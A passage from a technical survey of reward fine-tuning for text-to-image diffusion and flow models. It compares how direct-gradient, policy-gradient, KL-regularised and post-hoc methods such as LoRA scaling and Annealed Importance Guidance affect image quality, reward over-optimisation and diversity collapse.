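The fifth premise matters more. Developers usually stop training long before the reward reaches its maximum, and below the maximum the argument implies little about variety. Suppose a prompt has ten possible layouts, each scoring 0.30, and a better style would raise any of them to 0.34. A generator that adopts the better style averages 0.34 whether it keeps all ten layouts or always uses the same one. Because the objective ranks these outcomes equally, the training method may determine which one a run produces.

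The argument also doesn't fully explain AlignProp's collapse. It implies one image per prompt, but AlignProp's model made the same image for all prompts. That would be optimal for the aesthetic predictor, which scores images without using the prompt, but not for HPSv2, the reward Prabhudesai and colleagues used to compare truncation lengths, because HPSv2 also depends on how well the picture matches the prompt. A generator steadily approaching the maximum of HPSv2 should have kept drawing different subjects. The collapse to a single image therefore suggests unstable updates, as does its speed.

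The early sampling steps affect variety the most. Jena and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional distribution that has two narrow peaks, at −1 and 1. They add noise to a sample and then denoise it with the exact formula. After heavy noise, the result can land on either peak, while after light noise it returns to the nearest one. In an image generator, the early steps similarly determine the layout. Even training with a gradient from the last step can reduce the variety of layouts, because the early steps use the same weights.

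### Whether direct gradients make hacking worse

Shen and colleagues argue that direct-gradient methods are more prone to hacking because most of them train only a few late steps. The gradient itself may also contribute, because a reward's derivative covers every direction in which the pixels could change, including unnatural ones. A policy gradient learns only from differences between images that the generator has made, so it should find unnatural patterns more slowly. The cat textures that DRaFT added to other animals and the high-frequency noise that ReFL learned are consistent with this explanation.

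Shen and colleagues' comparison of early, full and late training intervals tests the claim about late steps. Annotators most often picked the late-step model as the worst. All three runs used PickScore and omitted Direct-Align's usual reduction in the weight of late steps, so they differed only in the range of noise levels.

Because all three runs used reward gradients, the differences between them must come from the noise levels. Another test supports this. When Shen and colleagues removed either early-step training or the reduced weight on late steps from their method, the example images became oversaturated and less natural.

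But Shen and colleagues do not report the reward that each of the three models reached. If late-step training raises PickScore faster, the late-step model may look worse only because it reached a higher score, and the other two might produce the same bad images at that score. Annotators also chose the worst of three pictures without comparing them with the original model's. The early-step model's low rate therefore means that it looked better than the other two, but it may still have hacked the reward to some extent.

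### Hacking and collapse under policy gradients

Policy-gradient training can produce the same faults without using the reward's gradient. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a policy-gradient method that updates every denoising step. With preference rewards, the images drifted towards recurring styles, colours and visual templates.

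Pass/fail rewards caused worse problems. Training on GenEval's checks alone raised the GenEval score from 0.20 to 0.98 (both measured without classifier-free guidance), but the pictures often had missing or simplified backgrounds. GenEval scores only the requested objects, not the rest of the scene. A penalty for moving away from the original model slowed the rise in reward, but at comparable rewards the images had similar faults with and without the penalty.

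Chen and colleagues measured the loss of diversity directly. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, divided equally between faces, artistic styles, layouts and tones. It uses four measures:

- Face similarity is the average similarity between generated faces, according to a face-recognition network. Lower values mean more variety.
- Style coverage estimates how much of a collection of real paintings the generated styles cover, relative to a second set of real paintings.
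- Layout spread is 1 minus the average overlap between the positions of objects in different images for the same prompt.
- Tonal spread adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across the images.

The paper that introduced D²-Align compared versions of FLUX.1-dev trained with two policy-gradient methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, and two direct-gradient methods, SRPO and D²-Align. D²-Align also corrects some of the reward's bias. The training reward was HPSv2.1 except where the table adds CLIP.

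| Generator | HPSv2.1 | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout spread | Tonal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, with CLIP | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

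With HPSv2.1 as the only reward, both policy-gradient methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, lost variety on all four measures. Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and lost the most variety, including three quarters of the original model's style coverage. When twenty evaluators chose which generator best reflected the requested variety of tones, they picked the original model 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

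Three of the measures compare images made for different prompts, so a low score can mean that the generator ignores a request for Cubism or dim lighting. Only layout spread measures variety among images made for the same prompt, which is the kind the point-mass argument is about. Layout spread fell too, so the policy-gradient models lost variety both across prompts and within a single prompt.

These results rule out the idea that hacking and collapse come only from reward gradients or from training only late steps. They do not show which approach is worse. SRPO kept more variety than Flow-GRPO, but its HPSv2.1 score was lower than the original model's, so it had hardly optimised that reward.

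### A human study on FLUX.1-dev

Shen and colleagues asked people to rate images from FLUX.1-dev and five fine-tuned versions of it. They used 500 prompts, the first 125 from each of four categories in the HPDv2 benchmark. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part, and five annotators rated the images for each prompt.

The annotators graded prompt match, realism, detail and aesthetic quality as excellent, good, pass or fail. An image was excellent overall only if it was excellent on every criterion. For realism and detail, annotators lowered the grade by one level for each flaw that stood out against the other images. The table gives the percentage of excellent ratings.

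| Generator | HPSv2.1 | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

Every version that gained on HPSv2.1 received fewer excellent ratings overall than the original model. That includes DanceGRPO, which uses policy gradients. DRaFT-LV's drop of 0.6 points could be due to chance, because a rate near 5% has a standard error of up to one percentage point if each generator made one picture per prompt. ReFL's drop of 2.2 points is more likely to be real.

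The ratings conflict with the simple explanation that training late steps causes reward hacking. DRaFT-LV trains only the last step, yet it lost the least and matched the original model on realism. Direct-Align trains across the noise levels and gives late steps less weight, but it did worse on realism. The interval experiment used PickScore and this study used HPSv2.1, so the effect of late steps may depend on the reward.

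Human comparisons for ReFL and DRTune showed that the same kind of training had improved older generators. The result on FLUX.1-dev probably differs because HPSv2 was trained on pictures from weaker generators. It can reward correcting faults that are common in Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures. FLUX.1-dev makes fewer of these faults, so more of the gain in score has to come from colour and smoothness.

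The baselines in this study were weak, however. Shen and colleagues wrote their own code for ReFL and DRaFT-LV and used the published settings for DanceGRPO. All three raised HPSv2.1 by less than 0.01. Other groups obtained much larger gains on the same generator:

| Method | Gain, Shen and colleagues | Gain, LeapAlign experiments | Gain, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 0.009 | 0.077 | – |
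| DRaFT-LV | 0.007 | 0.078 | – |
| DanceGRPO | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.051 |

The test prompts differed, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap. The models in the human study were therefore only lightly optimised. The study is some evidence that ratings can fall before the reward has risen much. It does not show how people would rate the ReFL model that Liang and colleagues trained for their LeapAlign comparison, and they collected no human ratings themselves.

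SRPO's large lead should also be interpreted cautiously, because the same team designed its reward and the rating instructions. The reward favours images that match a word such as "realistic" over images that match an unwanted description. It aims to remove oily surfaces, oversaturated colours and overly simple textures, which the instructions listed among the flaws. The study therefore shows that SRPO achieved its aim, but it favours SRPO over methods that did not share that aim.

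Chen and colleagues asked 20 evaluators to choose the best of five generators' pictures for 100 prompts. For preservation of detail, the evaluators chose the team's own method, D²-Align, 61.7% of the time and SRPO 16.5% of the time, below the 20% that an equal split would give. SRPO came first in a separate study by the team that developed it.

### Comparisons at equal reward

To find out whether direct gradients cause more reward hacking than policy gradients, researchers would need to train a model with each method to the same score on the same reward, then compare the quality and variety of the images. Otherwise the faster method may look worse only because it has optimised the reward further. Published studies rarely make this comparison.

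Shen and colleagues' study unintentionally comes close to this. It trained models with ReFL, DanceGRPO and DRaFT-LV, all using HPSv2.1 as the reward, and their final scores were within 0.002 of one another. DanceGRPO's overall rating was between those of the two direct-gradient methods, so neither approach rated consistently higher. DanceGRPO scored lowest on GenEval, at 0.585, while DRaFT-LV scored 0.636 and ReFL scored higher still. The study did not measure diversity, and the reward gains were so small that the methods' results could still diverge with more training.

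Chen and colleagues report a second pair of models with nearly matching scores, at a higher reward than the first. D²-Align and the version of Flow-GRPO trained with CLIP both reached 0.343 on HPSv2.1 and 0.636 on GenEval. D²-Align, the direct-gradient model, produced more varied images by all four measures. Its style coverage was 0.253, nearly twice Flow-GRPO's 0.133.

But the two models were trained with different rewards and for different lengths of time. D²-Align learned a correction to its reward over 3,000 steps and then updated the generator for only 20, while Flow-GRPO trained for 300 steps. Chen and colleagues also added the correction to DanceGRPO and report that it reduced the collapse there too. So at least part of D²-Align's advantage in variety probably comes from the corrected reward rather than from reward gradients.

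## Training towards a reward-weighted distribution instead of the maximum

Maximising the average reward alone pushes a generator towards one top-scoring image per prompt. A common remedy is to penalise the generator for moving away from the original model, usually with a term based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With this penalty, the best generator makes the same range of images as the original model but produces high-scoring ones more often.

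### The tilted distribution

For one prompt, let $p_{\text{base}}$ be the original model's distribution over images and $p$ the fine-tuned model's. The KL-regularised objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it grows as $p$ puts more probability on images that the original model rarely makes. The KL weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

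To find the optimum, define the tilted distribution

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(x) = \beta\log\big(p^*(x)/p_{\text{base}}(x)\big) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $p_{\text{base}}$ and leaves

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on $p$, the objective is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, which means $p = p^*$.

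Suppose a prompt has three types of image with original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 2 and 3. With $\beta = 1$, the tilt multiplies the probabilities by $e$, $e^2$ and $e^3$ and rescales them to sum to 1:

| KL weight | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 2.03 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 2.35 |
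| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 2.76 |
| Towards 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

At $\beta = 1$ the tilted distribution scores 2.03 on the full objective. A generator that always makes type 3 has a higher average reward, but its penalty of 1.61 brings its score down to 1.39, below the original model's 1.70.

Images with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so the KL-regularised objective favours keeping all ten of the equally good layouts in the earlier example. The penalty also keeps the spread from shrinking to zero in the earlier one-number example with reward $-(x-3)^2$. If the original generator has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, the tilted distribution for $\beta = 1$ has a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.58.

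### The bias from the starting noise

This KL divergence is hard to compute for finished images, so training uses the same noisy sampling steps as policy gradients, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the added noise. Moving a step's mean by $\delta$ gives a KL divergence of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/(2s_i^2)$ for that step, and adding these up over all steps gives the divergence between whole sampling chains.

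Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, showed that penalising this sum generally leads to the wrong distribution. The generator can change what happens after the starting noise $x_N$, but not the noise itself, so the penalised optimum tilts the images separately for each starting noise:

$$p(x_N, x_0) = p_{\text{base}}(x_N, x_0)\,\frac{e^{r(x_0)/\beta}}{Z(x_N)}, \qquad Z(x_N) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\,\big|\,x_N\big]$$

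The divisor $Z(x_N)$ varies with the noise, and this causes the bias.

In the three-type example, suppose half of all starting noises always lead to type 1, and the other half lead to type 2 with probability 0.6 and type 3 with probability 0.4. The overall probabilities are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, tilting has no effect on the first half, because it has only one possible outcome. In the second half, the probabilities of types 2 and 3 become 0.36 and 0.64. The overall probabilities are then 0.50, 0.18 and 0.32, instead of the intended 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

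A deterministic sampler is the extreme case. Each starting noise leads to exactly one image, so there are no alternative images to shift probability towards, and with $s_i = 0$ any change incurs an infinite penalty.

If the finished image is independent of the starting noise, $Z(x_N)$ is a constant and the bias disappears. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a sampler memoryless. For flow matching, a memoryless step is

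$$x_{i-1} = x_i - h_i\left(2v_i + \frac{x_i}{1-\sigma_i}\right) + s_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad s_i^2 = \frac{2h_i\sigma_i}{1-\sigma_i}$$

The added noise is very large near the start and shrinks towards the end, so the early steps erase the starting noise. With 25 equal steps, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 at a noise level of 0.96 and 0.06 at 0.04. The formula divides by zero at pure noise, so the implementation shifts the schedule slightly. In diffusion models, the same condition gives DDPM, the original noisy sampler that DDIM replaced.

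Only training needs the extra noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that a model fine-tuned to the optimum with the memoryless schedule produces the tilted distribution with any sampler in this family, including the usual deterministic one. They also proved that other training schedules do not guarantee this. In a one-dimensional test, constant noise produced visibly wrong distributions, while the memoryless schedule reproduced the tilted one.

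### Adjoint Matching

The memoryless schedule defines the right problem, and Adjoint Matching is a method for solving it. At each latent, the best change to the velocity is proportional to the gradient of a value function, which measures how good the images reachable from that latent are:

$$V(x_i) = \log\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\,\big|\,x_i\big]$$

Adjoint Matching estimates this gradient by carrying the reward gradient back along a sampled chain. One update works as follows:

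1. Run the memoryless sampler with the current model, without storing activations.
2. Compute the reward gradient at the finished latent, $b_0 = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\partial r/\partial x_0$.
3. Carry it back towards the noise through the frozen original model, with the derivative taken at $x_{i-1}$:

$$b_i = b_{i-1} - h_i\left(2\frac{\partial v^{\text{base}}}{\partial x} + \frac{I}{1-\sigma_{i-1}}\right)^{\!\top} b_{i-1}$$

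4. Treat $b_i$ as a constant and train the velocity at every step towards a fixed target:

$$v_\theta(x_i) \;\to\; v^{\text{base}}(x_i) - \frac{\sigma_i}{1-\sigma_i}\,b_i$$

Step 4 minimises a squared error, weighted in proportion to $(1-\sigma_i)/\sigma_i$. No gradient passes from one step to another during this regression.

The exact derivative of the KL-regularised objective also includes terms for how the fine-tuned model's changes depend on the latent. These terms average to zero at the optimum, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues drop them and call the result the lean adjoint. It takes less computation and can vary less between samples. The lean adjoint leads to the same optimum, but *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) points out that it is not generally the true pathwise gradient.

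A one-number generator allows an exact check. Let the original images be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, let the reward be $x$, and let $\beta = 1$. The tilted distribution has mean 1 and the same variance. As the steps become small, the recursion gives

$$b = \frac{1-\sigma}{(1-\sigma)^2+\sigma^2}$$

This falls to zero at pure noise, as it should when the starting noise carries no information about the image. The target lowers the velocity by $\sigma/\big((1-\sigma)^2+\sigma^2\big)$, which is exactly the difference between the velocities of flow-matching models for images centred at 1 and at 0.

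For the main experiment, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained their own text-to-image flow model and fine-tuned it on ImageReward multiplied by a factor $\lambda$, where a larger $\lambda$ has the same effect as a smaller KL weight. Every method had roughly the same training time. The scores below average three runs, each tested on 1,000 prompts with a deterministic sampler. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt, measured by DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgments of visual similarity.

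| Training method | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.15 | 17.89 | 56.5 |
| ReFL | 19.07 | 23.06 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 19.37 | 24.37 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT through all 40 steps | 19.45 | 24.06 | 36.5 |
| Exact adjoint, $\lambda = 12{,}500$ | 18.98 | 21.34 | 48.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, $\lambda = 1{,}000$ | 19.57 | 23.29 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, $\lambda = 12{,}500$ | 19.76 | 24.49 | 37.2 |

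The gains carried over to PickScore and HPSv2, two preference models that no run used for training. With the larger $\lambda$, Adjoint Matching matched DRaFT-1 on HPSv2 and kept about a third more diversity. At the same $\lambda$, the exact adjoint made much less progress on both scores in the time allowed, which supports dropping the extra terms.

However, DRaFT with backpropagation through all 40 steps came close to Adjoint Matching on HPSv2 and diversity, even without a KL penalty. Some of Adjoint Matching's advantage over DRaFT-1 may therefore come from sending gradients to every step. The image results can't confirm that the model reached the tilted distribution, because other distributions could have the same scores and diversity.

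By the same rough count as before, the method needs at least 300 network evaluations per image for a 50-step chain, compared with 200 for the full reward gradient. The signal still passes through a long product of Jacobians, so it can explode.

### VGG-Flow and gradient-informed GFlowNets

Two related methods estimate the value gradient without a long backward pass. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment*, introduced VGG-Flow, which keeps the deterministic sampler. It replaces the KL divergence with the squared change in velocity, added up along the chain, so that changing a deterministic sampler has a finite cost. The best velocity change is again proportional to a value gradient, which VGG-Flow estimates as the sum of two parts:

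- the reward gradient at the one-step clean prediction, carried back to the latent and given less weight at high noise;
- a correction from a small second network, trained to make the estimates at neighbouring times consistent and to match the true reward gradient at the finished image.

This penalty does not produce the tilted distribution exactly. In the one-number example above, with a penalty weight of 1, it would move the mean to 1.57 instead of 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their result is a good approximation only when the penalty weight is relatively small.

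They trained Stable Diffusion 3 for 400 updates with each method. Diversity here is the variance of DreamSim features within a batch, so the numbers can't be compared with those in the previous table.

| Method | HPSv2 | Diversity after HPSv2 training | PickScore | Diversity after PickScore training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.280 | 22.4 | 21.81 | 27.8 |
| ReFL | 0.387 | 14.1 | 23.19 | 17.7 |
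| DRaFT | 0.376 | 15.1 | 23.00 | 19.0 |
| Adjoint Matching | 0.359 | 14.1 | 22.78 | 19.7 |
| VGG-Flow | 0.386 | 18.4 | 23.21 | 20.9 |

VGG-Flow and ReFL reached almost the same reward in both experiments, and VGG-Flow kept more diversity. But VGG-Flow did not clearly stay closer to the original model. The FID between its images and the original model's was slightly lower than ReFL's after HPSv2 training (1,161 against 1,195) and slightly higher after PickScore training (1,058 against 997).

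Adjoint Matching did much worse in the VGG-Flow experiments than in its original paper. It needed 32-bit precision, and samples whose gradients were too large had to be discarded. The two papers used different generators and settings, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the method.

The other method starts from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, a framework for training a step-by-step sampler to produce each outcome with probability proportional to its reward. The central condition is detailed balance, which requires the probability flowing forward from one state to the next to equal the probability flowing back. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) takes the logarithm of this condition and differentiates it with respect to the latent, so that the result includes the reward's gradient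 as well as its value. It then subtracts the same condition for the original model.

If the resulting equations hold at every step, the generator samples from the tilted distribution. The sampler is DDPM, whose noise schedule is already memoryless. The training signal is again the reward gradient, evaluated at a one-step prediction, plus a learned correction. Because the reward can change abruptly between similar images, the program averages the reward gradient over three copies of the image, each with a tiny amount of added noise.

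On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this method raised the aesthetic score from 5.83 to 7.90 in 200 updates and kept 83% of the original diversity, while DRaFT-1 reached 10.16 and kept 12%. These final models had very different rewards, but Liu and colleagues also compared checkpoints from during training and found that their method balanced reward and diversity better than ReFL or DRaFT.

### How the methods carry the gradient back

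*Reward Score Matching*, from April 2026, shows that all these methods can be written as one regression. Each trains the network towards the original model's prediction plus an estimate of the value gradient. ReFL and DRaFT fit the same form, with a KL weight of zero if they have no penalty. The main difference is how the reward gradient reaches a given step:

| Method | Image scored | Route back to step $i$ |
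|---|---|---|
| ReFL | one-step prediction from $x_i$ | none; the gradient at the prediction is used directly |
| VGG-Flow | one-step prediction from $x_i$ | through the prediction to $x_i$ |
| Gradient-informed GFlowNet | one-step prediction from $x_{i-1}$ | through the prediction to $x_{i-1}$ |
| DRaFT-K | finished image | through all later steps, for the last $K$ steps only |
| Adjoint Matching | finished image | through all later steps of the original model |

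The learned correction networks in VGG-Flow and the GFlowNet method had a negligible effect. They are meant to remove the error of the one-step prediction, but the training loss pushes their output close to zero at every noise level. The methods therefore remain biased, and the proofs that assume an exact correction don't apply to the trained models.

Both methods also give the early steps little weight, which hides the bias but leaves those steps poorly trained. This had gone largely unnoticed because earlier tests mostly rewarded beauty. The original designs did much worse with HPSv2.1 as the reward and GenEval-style training prompts, where content matters more.

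The proposed redesign drops the correction network. It uses the reward gradient at the finished image directly at every step, as DRTune does with its scored image, and gives early steps more weight. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium, it raised the reward substantially faster than the version with the network, with a similar balance between reward and distance from the original model. The redesign did not eliminate reward hacking.

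### Regularising the generated images directly

Most methods implement the KL penalty as a squared difference between the fine-tuned and original velocities. If the sampler is noisy and the squared differences are suitably weighted, this penalty equals the divergence between whole sampling chains. The chain divergence is at least as large as the divergence between the finished images, and it can be large even when the finished images have hardly changed.

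Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, add a term that depends on the generated images themselves. Their October 2026 method, DFR, gives each image an extra reward based on how it compares with other images. They tested three versions:

- DFR-DS rewards an image for looking different from others for the same prompt, according to DreamSim.
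- DFR-MMD rewards distance from the model's other images and closeness to the original model's images, both measured on latents.
- DFR-FD corrects shifts in the average image features and in how they vary.

The optimum is still a tilted distribution, but the reward in its exponent now depends on the distribution itself. In the three-type example, if images of the same type have a similarity of 1 and images of different types have a similarity of 0, the DreamSim version subtracts each type's current probability from its reward, so the most common type loses the most reward. With both weights equal to 1, the probabilities settle at about 0.21, 0.31 and 0.48, instead of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

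Passaro and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's checks and, separately, on rendering text correctly. They compared each model at the first checkpoint to reach a given score and averaged the results over three runs. DFR extends RAM, a policy-gradient method with a velocity penalty, and uses only the value of the extra reward, so the experiments do not test reward gradients.

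| Training method | Diversity at GenEval 0.96 | FID from original at GenEval 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| RAM with the best KL weight | 0.174 | 120 |
| DFR-MMD | 0.196 | 111 |
| DFR-FD | 0.193 | 112 |
| DFR-DS | 0.225 | 114 |

The original model's diversity was 0.302, so even the best version recovered only about 40% of the diversity lost with RAM. The diversity scores come from a part of DreamSim that none of the versions used in training, which makes the gain more credible. DFR made each training step take 3–9% longer. A direct-gradient method could in principle differentiate the extra reward too, and the paper cites an earlier method, Flow Density Control, that uses such gradients.

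### What the KL penalty achieves

The experiments in *Explicit Critic Guidance* (May 2026) are a serious argument against relying on the KL penalty. Liang and colleagues saw similar faults with and without it at comparable rewards, which suggests that it mainly delays reward hacking.

In theory, a KL penalty should do more than delay the model's drift from the original. The reward-weighted distribution maximises average reward minus the penalty, so no distribution with the same average reward has a smaller KL divergence from the original model. A fully trained model should therefore be at least as close to the original as an unpenalised model with the same reward. This isn't guaranteed if training is unfinished or the penalty only bounds the divergence.

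Passaro and colleagues' runs with different KL weights support the theory on diversity. For text rendering, they compared RAM models at the same score of 0.96:

| KL weight | Diversity | FID from original | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.128 | 219 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.185 | 138 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 0.192 | 137 | 2.05 |

The original model's diversity was 0.258. A higher penalty weight doubled the training time but preserved about half of the diversity lost with the weakest penalty. The benefit was smaller on GenEval, where raising the weight from 1 to 3 increased diversity from 0.163 to 0.184 at a score of 0.95. A weight of 4 kept the model from reaching that score in every run.

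These findings are compatible with the objection. Passaro and colleagues measured variety and distance from the original model, while Liang and colleagues looked for faults in the images and reported no figures for this comparison. A penalty can preserve variety and still let the model exploit errors in the reward.

Even a model that matched the tilted distribution perfectly would reproduce the errors in the reward. Suppose the original model makes glossy pictures 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 2 points higher than equally good natural ones. With $\beta = 1$, the tilt multiplies the odds of a glossy picture by $e^2$, so 45% of pictures are glossy. With $\beta = 0.5$, 86% are.

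The KL penalty protects much better against patterns that the original model almost never makes. If the original model makes an unnatural pixel pattern with probability one in a billion, a 5-point reward advantage raises that to only about one in seven million at $\beta = 1$. The penalty should therefore help most with adversarial patterns and least with faults that are already common, such as gloss, strong colours or empty backgrounds.

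Correcting those common faults requires a different reward. When Liang and colleagues added HPSv2.1 to GenEval's checks, the pictures kept the requested objects and regained richer backgrounds. Training long enough still brought the shortcuts back, so the researchers also recommend stopping early.

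## Practical checks on over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is training so far on a reward that the images get worse while the score still rises. A KL penalty slows the generator's drift from the original model but does not correct the reward's errors. Researchers have proposed several other checks, some that limit how far the generator changes and others that alter the reward.

### Early stopping

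The simplest check is to save copies of the model during training and keep one from before the images deteriorated. This can work because the images often improve before they get worse, as they did in the DRaFT runs on animal prompts. The developer needs some measure other than the training reward to choose the copy, since that reward usually keeps rising even as the images deteriorate.

The period in which early stopping gives a good model can be short. In one training run in *CoRe*, the share of videos with substantial motion was 84% after 350 updates, 71% after 400 and 17% after 450. Early stopping also can't help with a fault that appears almost immediately. In the human study by Shen and colleagues, ratings of ReFL's pictures fell when the HPSv2.1 score had risen by less than 0.01.

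### The hinge loss

A hinge loss like the one in ReFL, $\max(0, m - r(x_0))$, gives no gradient for an image once its reward reaches the threshold $m$. If all the images for a prompt reach it, the loss is zero whether they are varied or identical, so the objective no longer favours collapse onto the highest-scoring one. In the earlier example of three images that score 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32, a threshold of 0.30 would give all three zero loss.

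This protection works only if images reach the threshold. In the LeapAlign experiments, Liang and colleagues set it to 0.55 for HPSv2.1, but the trained model averaged only 0.409 on test prompts. They also tried other thresholds, always with HPSv2.1 as the training reward:

| Threshold | HPSv2.1 | HPSv3 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.386 | 15.36 | 23.47 | 1.35 |
| 0.55 | 0.409 | 15.77 | 23.71 | 1.51 |
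| 0.75 | 0.409 | 15.73 | 23.71 | 1.48 |
| 0.95 | 0.402 | 15.73 | 23.51 | 1.39 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that a low threshold trains the model too little and a high one makes training too aggressive. The low threshold clearly had an effect, but the average score still ended above 0.35, probably because the same weights generate every image, so training on the low-scoring images raised the scores of the others too.

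The evidence about high thresholds is weaker. The gradient below the threshold doesn't depend on $m$, so thresholds of 0.75 and 0.95 give different gradients only for images that score above 0.75, nearly twice the final average. Few images, if any, can have scored that high, so the difference between the last two rows is probably variation between runs. Even at 0.55, the hinge may have had very little effect. It probably mattered more with HPSv3 as the reward, because the trained model averaged 12.6, close to the threshold of 13.5.

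LeapAlign also keeps a running average of the weights. Liang and colleagues considered this enough to prevent overfitting when they trained ReFL without its pretraining loss. Each update keeps 99.5% of the old average, so if the average starts from the original weights, those weights still make up 22% of it after 300 updates. Averaging therefore also keeps the model closer to the original.

### Scaling and mixing LoRA weights

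After training, LoRA scaling moves the fine-tuned model back toward the pretrained one by multiplying the LoRA update by a factor $s$ between 0 and 1. The user can try many values of $s$ on one trained model, whereas each KL weight needs a separate training run.

Clark and colleagues compared LoRA scaling with early stopping and a KL penalty. They trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore to test whether the improvement carried over to another reward. LoRA scaling worked best. However, the two reward models started from the same CLIP network, so they may share errors. The KL penalty also covered only the last denoising step.

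Jena and colleagues compared LoRA scaling with a KL penalty on reward and diversity. LoRA scaling tended to do better for models trained on PickScore and worse for models trained on HPSv2. The KL penalty was hard to tune. Stable Diffusion XL looked best at a weight of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 looked best at 0.1 and broke down at 10. Each weight took 32 GPU-hours to test.

Jena and colleagues also show that LoRA scaling can be equivalent to a penalty on changing the weights. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the trained ones. Suppose training has reached a minimum of its loss, and the loss near it is a quadratic with curvature matrix $H$. Adding a penalty of strength $a$, weighted by the same $H$, moves the minimum to the point where

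$$H(\theta - \theta_0 - \Delta) + aH(\theta - \theta_0) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \theta_0 + \frac{\Delta}{1+a}$$

Scaling the correction by 0.5 therefore corresponds to $a = 1$. This is only a rough guide, because real reward training rarely stops at a minimum and the loss is unlikely to be quadratic all the way back to the original weights. In practice, scaling weakens both the wanted and unwanted changes.

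When Clark and colleagues mixed corrections trained on PickScore and HPSv2, the images were more saturated and more detailed than the original model's. Mixing can balance two styles, but it does not cancel a bias that both rewards share.

### Annealed Importance Guidance

LoRA scaling weakens the fine-tuning equally at every sampling step. Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), which Jena and colleagues introduced, weakens it mainly at the early steps, where the model settles on a layout. At each step, AIG mixes the predictions of the original and fine-tuned models:

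$$\epsilon_{\text{AIG}} = \gamma(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{base}} + \big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,\epsilon_{\text{tuned}}$$

The weight $\gamma$ on the original model falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. The original model therefore determines the layout, with its usual variety, and the fine-tuned model then adds the style that the reward favours. AIG needs no further training, but it roughly doubles the computation for sampling because most steps use both models.

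Jena and colleagues tested AIG on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL, each trained with DRaFT-1 on PickScore or HPSv2. AIG balanced reward and diversity better than LoRA scaling or a KL penalty in all four combinations, although its lead was smaller for the HPSv2 models. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people judged AIG's images more varied and higher in quality than those from the unmodified DRaFT models. The study did not compare AIG with LoRA scaling, which would have been a harder test.

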